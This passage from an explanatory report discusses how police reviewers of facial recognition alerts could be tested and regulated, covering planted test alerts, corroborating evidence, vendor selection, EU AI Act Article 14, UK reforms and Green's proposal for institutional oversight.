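The EDPS paper describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fake dangerous items into airport X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback on misses, which they would otherwise never discover. Becker and colleagues' experiment supports the idea, since planting targets reduced misses.

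Planting test alerts is still only a proposal for face recognition, but it would fill the largest gap in police statistics. Police could use known false alerts to measure how often operators accept the wrong person, and known true alerts to measure how often they dismiss the right one. If operators accept about 21% of false alerts, a force would need roughly 255 judgements of false alerts, spread over many different faces, to measure that share to within five percentage points. London's cameras produced 17 false alerts in nine and a half months, so collecting 255 real ones at that rate would take about 12 years.

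Planting false alerts can also do harm if nearly all real alerts are correct. London's cameras raise about ten alerts per deployment, so planting one false alert at each would increase the false share from 0.6% to about 10%. That might make operators more sceptical of every alert. If they dismissed 1% more of the year's true alerts, they would miss about 29 targets, which is more than the number of unplanted false alerts they could stop.

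A force could avoid this by testing operators in separate sessions. But radiologists missed far more cancers in routine work than in the laboratory, so separate tests may overstate how well operators perform. If a force plants alerts in live work, it must also make sure that no officer acts on one before the system withdraws it.

### Requiring evidence from outside the system

A rule requiring investigators to find evidence unrelated to the face addresses the failure behind the worst wrongful arrests. It would have to bar them from counting a second opinion on the resemblance as corroboration, which the existing police rule does not do.

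Suppose a candidate from a search has a 10% chance of being the culprit. If another reviewer with the volunteers' acceptance rates agrees that the faces match, the chance rises to about 26%. Suppose investigators instead look for the candidate's car near the scene, and would find it for 60% of culprits and 2% of innocent look-alikes. Finding the car raises the chance from 10% to about 77%.

This hypothetical rule would also stop an arrest in the 40% of cases where the candidate was guilty but the car was not near the crime. Investigators could look for other evidence, but that takes time, and searching phone or bank records may intrude on an innocent person's privacy. Facts already in the file, such as the victim's description of the offender's height or the distance between the candidate's home and the crime, are a sensible place to start.

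Support for this change comes from case reports and from Allegheny County, where staff corrected wrong scores when they could consult the underlying records. A trial would have to compare similar investigations with and without the rule, and count both the innocent people arrested and the culprits who escaped.

### Choosing the software and the reviewers together

Agencies usually compare algorithms by their error rates. Edakoth and colleagues recommend also considering how well people catch each algorithm's errors. In their method, testers set every algorithm to the same false match rates, so the comparison is fair even though each product uses its own scoring scale.

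For example, suppose one algorithm raises 100 false alerts and reviewers accept 29% of them, while another raises 150 and reviewers accept 17%. The first causes 29 false interventions and the second about 26. If both also find the same number of targets after review, the second is slightly better, although it looks much worse in a test of the software alone and gives reviewers 50 more alerts to check.

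The two percentages are the extremes that Edakoth and colleagues' results imply, but an agency would need to test many more pairs of faces than they did before choosing a supplier on that basis. The agency could use the same test to choose a threshold.

Kokje and colleagues suggest dividing the work another way, by sending people only the cases where the algorithm is uncertain. That fits their finding that wrong verdicts cluster near the threshold. But the highest-scoring alerts would then lead to action without review, including any involving very close look-alikes. This too is only a proposal, and some laws would forbid it.

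### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching for faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

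This "both must agree" rule should reduce false interventions, but it misses many targets if the reviewers often reject true alerts. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not expressly require that the second person not know the first person's answer. Without that requirement, the second check could become a formality.

An agency bound by the two-person rule also could not use the arrangement that did best in Phillips and colleagues' tests, which took the machine's answer alone when a reviewer was much less accurate than the machine. The agency could still choose more accurate reviewers, though the Act sets no minimum score for them.

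The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so police may not have to follow it. Wrong identifications in these areas can be among the most harmful.

Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The start date for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

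Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The standards matter because the law presumes that a system that meets them also meets the corresponding legal requirements.

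Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and two trained reviewers, but finding out how many false alerts those reviewers accept would require an experiment.

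The EDPS paper is closer to the experimental evidence than Article 14 is, though it is not a legal interpretation. It sets four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change its classifications, but some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

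The EDPS also wants external audits to examine how much reviewers depend on the system. It cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but such a high rate might be appropriate if the system is very accurate, so auditors would need to know which recommendations were wrong.

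Some of the paper's recommendations go beyond the evidence on face matching. It recommends confidence scores to help people judge a system's reliability, but similarity scores have barely helped reviewers catch wrong matches. It also suggests that delaying the system's advice can reduce automation bias. That may be true of people's first answers, but in Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, more people ended up agreeing with wrong verdicts when the advice was delayed.

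### What Britain plans to change

The EU's Act does not govern British police. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, sets out plans for a law covering facial recognition and similar technologies. The law would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators, and could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

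William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans but listed several unanswered questions in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He asked who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, what meaningful oversight will look like in practice, and which safeguards Parliament will write into law and which it will leave to a code of practice. Webster had seen practice differ between forces at recent live deployments.

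An oversight body with inspection powers could make forces publish comparable figures on their reviewers. It could require each force to test operators on the same true and false matches, report the results by ethnic group, and investigate a sample of dismissed alerts. Its powers and funding are still undecided. Webster expected the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

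### Requiring proof before an agency adopts a system

Green proposes a different approach, which he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm was suitable. It would also need evidence that its form of human review worked and that the algorithm improved people's decisions. The agency would have to publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an algorithm violated fundamental rights, the agency could not justify using it by adding a human reviewer.

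The main objection is that weak review may still be better than none. In the worked example, acting on every alert causes 100 false interventions, while the reviewer lets through only 21. If a government abolished review requirements because reviewers are unreliable, but agencies kept their systems running, many more people could suffer from false alerts.

Green agrees that governments should not simply abandon human oversight and rely on autonomous algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency that could not show that its review worked would not use the algorithm. The objection therefore applies to a careless version of his reform, or to the period before an existing system has passed its test. During that period, an agency still using the system could keep its reviewers and measure their performance.

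London's police credit live facial recognition with helping to make hundreds of arrests a year, and a long approval process could delay some of them. But the necessary tests of reviewers could be done quickly. A force could collect a few hundred reviewers' judgements on known matches and non-matches within weeks, then run a limited trial to check how reviewers perform in live work.

Those tests would show the public how many false interventions review prevents and how many targets it causes the agency to miss. The results could not settle how many missed targets are acceptable to spare one innocent person a police stop. Green's requirement for democratic approval would put that decision to the public rather than to the agency or its software supplier.
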